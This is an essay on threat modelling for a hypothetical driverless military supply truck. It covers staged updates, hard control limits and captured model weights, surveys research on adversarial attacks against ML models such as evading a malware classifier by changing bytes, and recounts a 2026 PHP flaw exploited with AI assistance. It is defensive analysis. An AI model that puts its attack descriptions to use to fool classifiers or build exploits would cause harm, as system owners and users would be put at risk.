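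RAND's 2026 extension covers what it calls algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a model, and lists 44 ways to obtain it. Some of this knowledge could leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for the highest security level, concerns data centres for the most advanced AI, and a truck parked in a field could not meet it.

A sensible army would probably use both methods. It would plan for the worst plausible attacker wherever a single failure could disable the whole fleet, and use estimates of yearly losses to choose between fences, cameras and guard dogs at the depot.

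### Choosing defences

The best place to start is with steps that appear in many attacks. In February 2026, MITRE published an investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in which it mapped attacks onto ATLAS and looked for the techniques that attackers depended on, which it called chokepoints. An engineer's password is a chokepoint for attacks on the truck. The gang needs it for its ransom, the technician may still remember it, and a spy could use it to copy the model. If every update needs approval from two people, each with a physical key, a password alone won't be enough for any of them.

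The army can also limit the damage from a malicious update. Suppose the server sends each new version to four trucks and waits a week before sending it to the other 36. If the update does its damage at once, the gang disables only four trucks, and the loss falls from $5 million to about $500,000. The expected yearly loss from the gang falls from $200,000 to $20,000. A patient gang would write an update that works normally for a month, so each truck also needs to store an older version that technicians can restore without the server.

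On the road, the control code should enforce a few limits whatever the model outputs, such as keeping the truck below 60 kilometres per hour and inside a strip of approved road. An enemy who causes the model to make errors could still cause a crash, but could not divert the truck 50 kilometres into the hills.

Deciding what the truck should do when it can't interpret what its sensors detect is harder. Civilian driverless vehicles usually stop, which is safe on most streets. An enemy can exploit this by presenting the truck with something it can't interpret wherever it would be easiest to rob. The army could have the truck push slowly past anything it doesn't recognise, but then it might run over an injured person lying in the road. Since there is no crew to protect, the army should accept losing some cargo. The truck should stop for anything that could be a person and call an operator, and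 if the radio is jammed, it should reverse the way it came.

Enemy soldiers will eventually capture a truck, and with it a copy of the model. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends protecting deployed weights with encryption and access controls. These measures would help if the truck were switched off. But the truck has to decrypt the weights to drive, so an enemy who captures one while it is running may still get them. Engineers should plan to replace the model within days of a capture.

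### Do real attackers calculate?

The one remaining defence, training the model to resist computer-generated patterns designed to fool it, is expensive. Whether the army should pay for it depends on a long argument about how attackers behave.

Researchers normally design such patterns with gradients, which show how much a slight increase in each number of an input would change the model's output. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, complained that papers on defences mostly studied "abstract, toy games" with no connection to a specific security concern. In the usual game, the attacker receives a picture and may change it only by an amount too small to notice, a rule that an enemy beside a road has no reason to follow.

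Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues brought together people from universities and industry for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022). *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that they could not identify a single attacker who used gradients in the real world. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point for programs that watch networks for break-ins. Outsiders can't see inside these programs or send them test inputs, so an intruder does better with simple changes made blindly. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and found that research often gives attackers information they would seldom have in practice.

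The obvious reply is that attackers take the easy routes because those routes are open. Once patrols can stop the $200 roadblock, the $8,000 attack becomes the cheapest, and once that is stopped too, the enemy may have to hire a mathematician to devise another. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a defence must withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. It reports bypassing seven of nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. This supports the reply, but it also means the army could pay for a hardened model and find it useless a year later.

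An attacker may not need gradients to get much the same result. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used gradients to attack the model that Gmail uses to sort attachments before scanning them for malware. Changing 13 bytes of a malicious file fooled the model about 90 per cent of the time. The paper accepts that real criminals may not work this way, but points out that someone could try changes at random and keep the best ones, which takes more attempts but much less mathematics.

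The critics are probably right about the gang, which wants a ransom and has no use for a road-sign pattern designed to fool the model. Their argument is weaker for the enemy army, because it relies largely on attackers being unable to see inside the model, and an army that captures a truck can study its model for as long as it likes. The engineers should still deal with roadblocks, jamming and passwords first. Being able to replace a model quickly will also help against every kind of deception, while a hardened model resists only the kinds its designers trained it on.

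### The PHP flaws and the need to revise

Suppose the army finished its threat model in March 2026. The supplier website runs on PHP, a programming language that about 70 per cent of websites use. The engineers knew of some old bugs in it and wrote that nobody could exploit them.

That was a reasonable thing to write at the time. In 2024 researchers had found several PHP bugs that looked worrying but seemed impossible to exploit, so nobody fixed them (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). Later in 2026 the security company Calif used AI to help build working attacks. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, Calif found one critical flaw using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, and Wiz, another security company, independently found that flaw and a second one. PHP's maintainers released a fix on 21 October.

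The flaws came from the way PHP handled fatal errors, such as running out of memory. An error could leave damaged data behind, which PHP might reuse when handling somebody else's request. An attacker could exploit this to read passwords from the server's memory or take the server over without logging in. Some of the faulty code was more than a decade old. It had been fairly safe because an attack needed a long chain of steps, adjusted to each server's memory layout. *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026), Wiz's account of the discovery, reports that AI models let the team build and adapt working attacks on several applications within hours. It concludes that the complexity of an attack may no longer do much to prevent it.

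Defenders have long relied on the delay between the discovery of a flaw and the first working attack, a security executive says in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026). In October that delay was very short. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Dream says it uncovered. The attacker, whom Dream believes to be Chinese, started with about 19,000 firewalls visible on the internet, narrowed them to 240 and broke into 24. Most of the break-ins took place on 23 and 24 October, two or three days after the fix came out. Dream found that the attacker had used the Chinese AI models DeepSeek and Kimi and had installed Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code.

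This account comes from one company, Dream, and the US cybersecurity agency declined to comment on it. The wider disaster many people feared had not happened by the end of October. Another company, GreyNoise, had counted at least six successful attacks, and Whittaker judged that the world had largely avoided mass hacking. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether security specialists overreacted. Website owners may have escaped because they reacted so strongly, with some taking their sites offline until they had installed the fix. Attackers also still had to tailor the attack to each kind of target, so skill still mattered, although it had become easier to obtain.

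That is enough to change the army's ranking. If the gang can now get in through the supplier website and its chance of success increases from 2 to 10 per cent, its yearly figure rises from $200,000 to $1 million. The gang would then rank far above the enemy army whether the chance of war is 2 or 5 per cent.

RAND's grades need reassessing for the same reason. They classify attackers by number of people, time and budget, and AI changes how much ten people can do in a month. In the IFP essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI to make attackers with fewer resources increasingly capable. An army that protected its website against grade 3 attackers in 2024 may now face a gang of the same size that can do what used to take a state agency.

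The PHP case also shows that two of the army's defences conflict. Waiting a week before a full update protects the trucks from a malicious version, but a website that waited a week in October would have been open to attack for days after the first break-ins. The army needs a faster procedure for urgent fixes to anything on the internet, with two people still approving each fix. It can keep the week's wait for updates to the trucks' own model.

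Reviewing the whole threat model once a year would be too slow for changes like these. The engineers could instead date each assumption and note the event that should make them check it again. They would reconsider "nobody can exploit these bugs" whenever a much stronger AI model comes out, and "the enemy has no copy of our model" as soon as a truck goes missing. They would revisit the 2 per cent chance of war if the neighbouring country called up its reservists.
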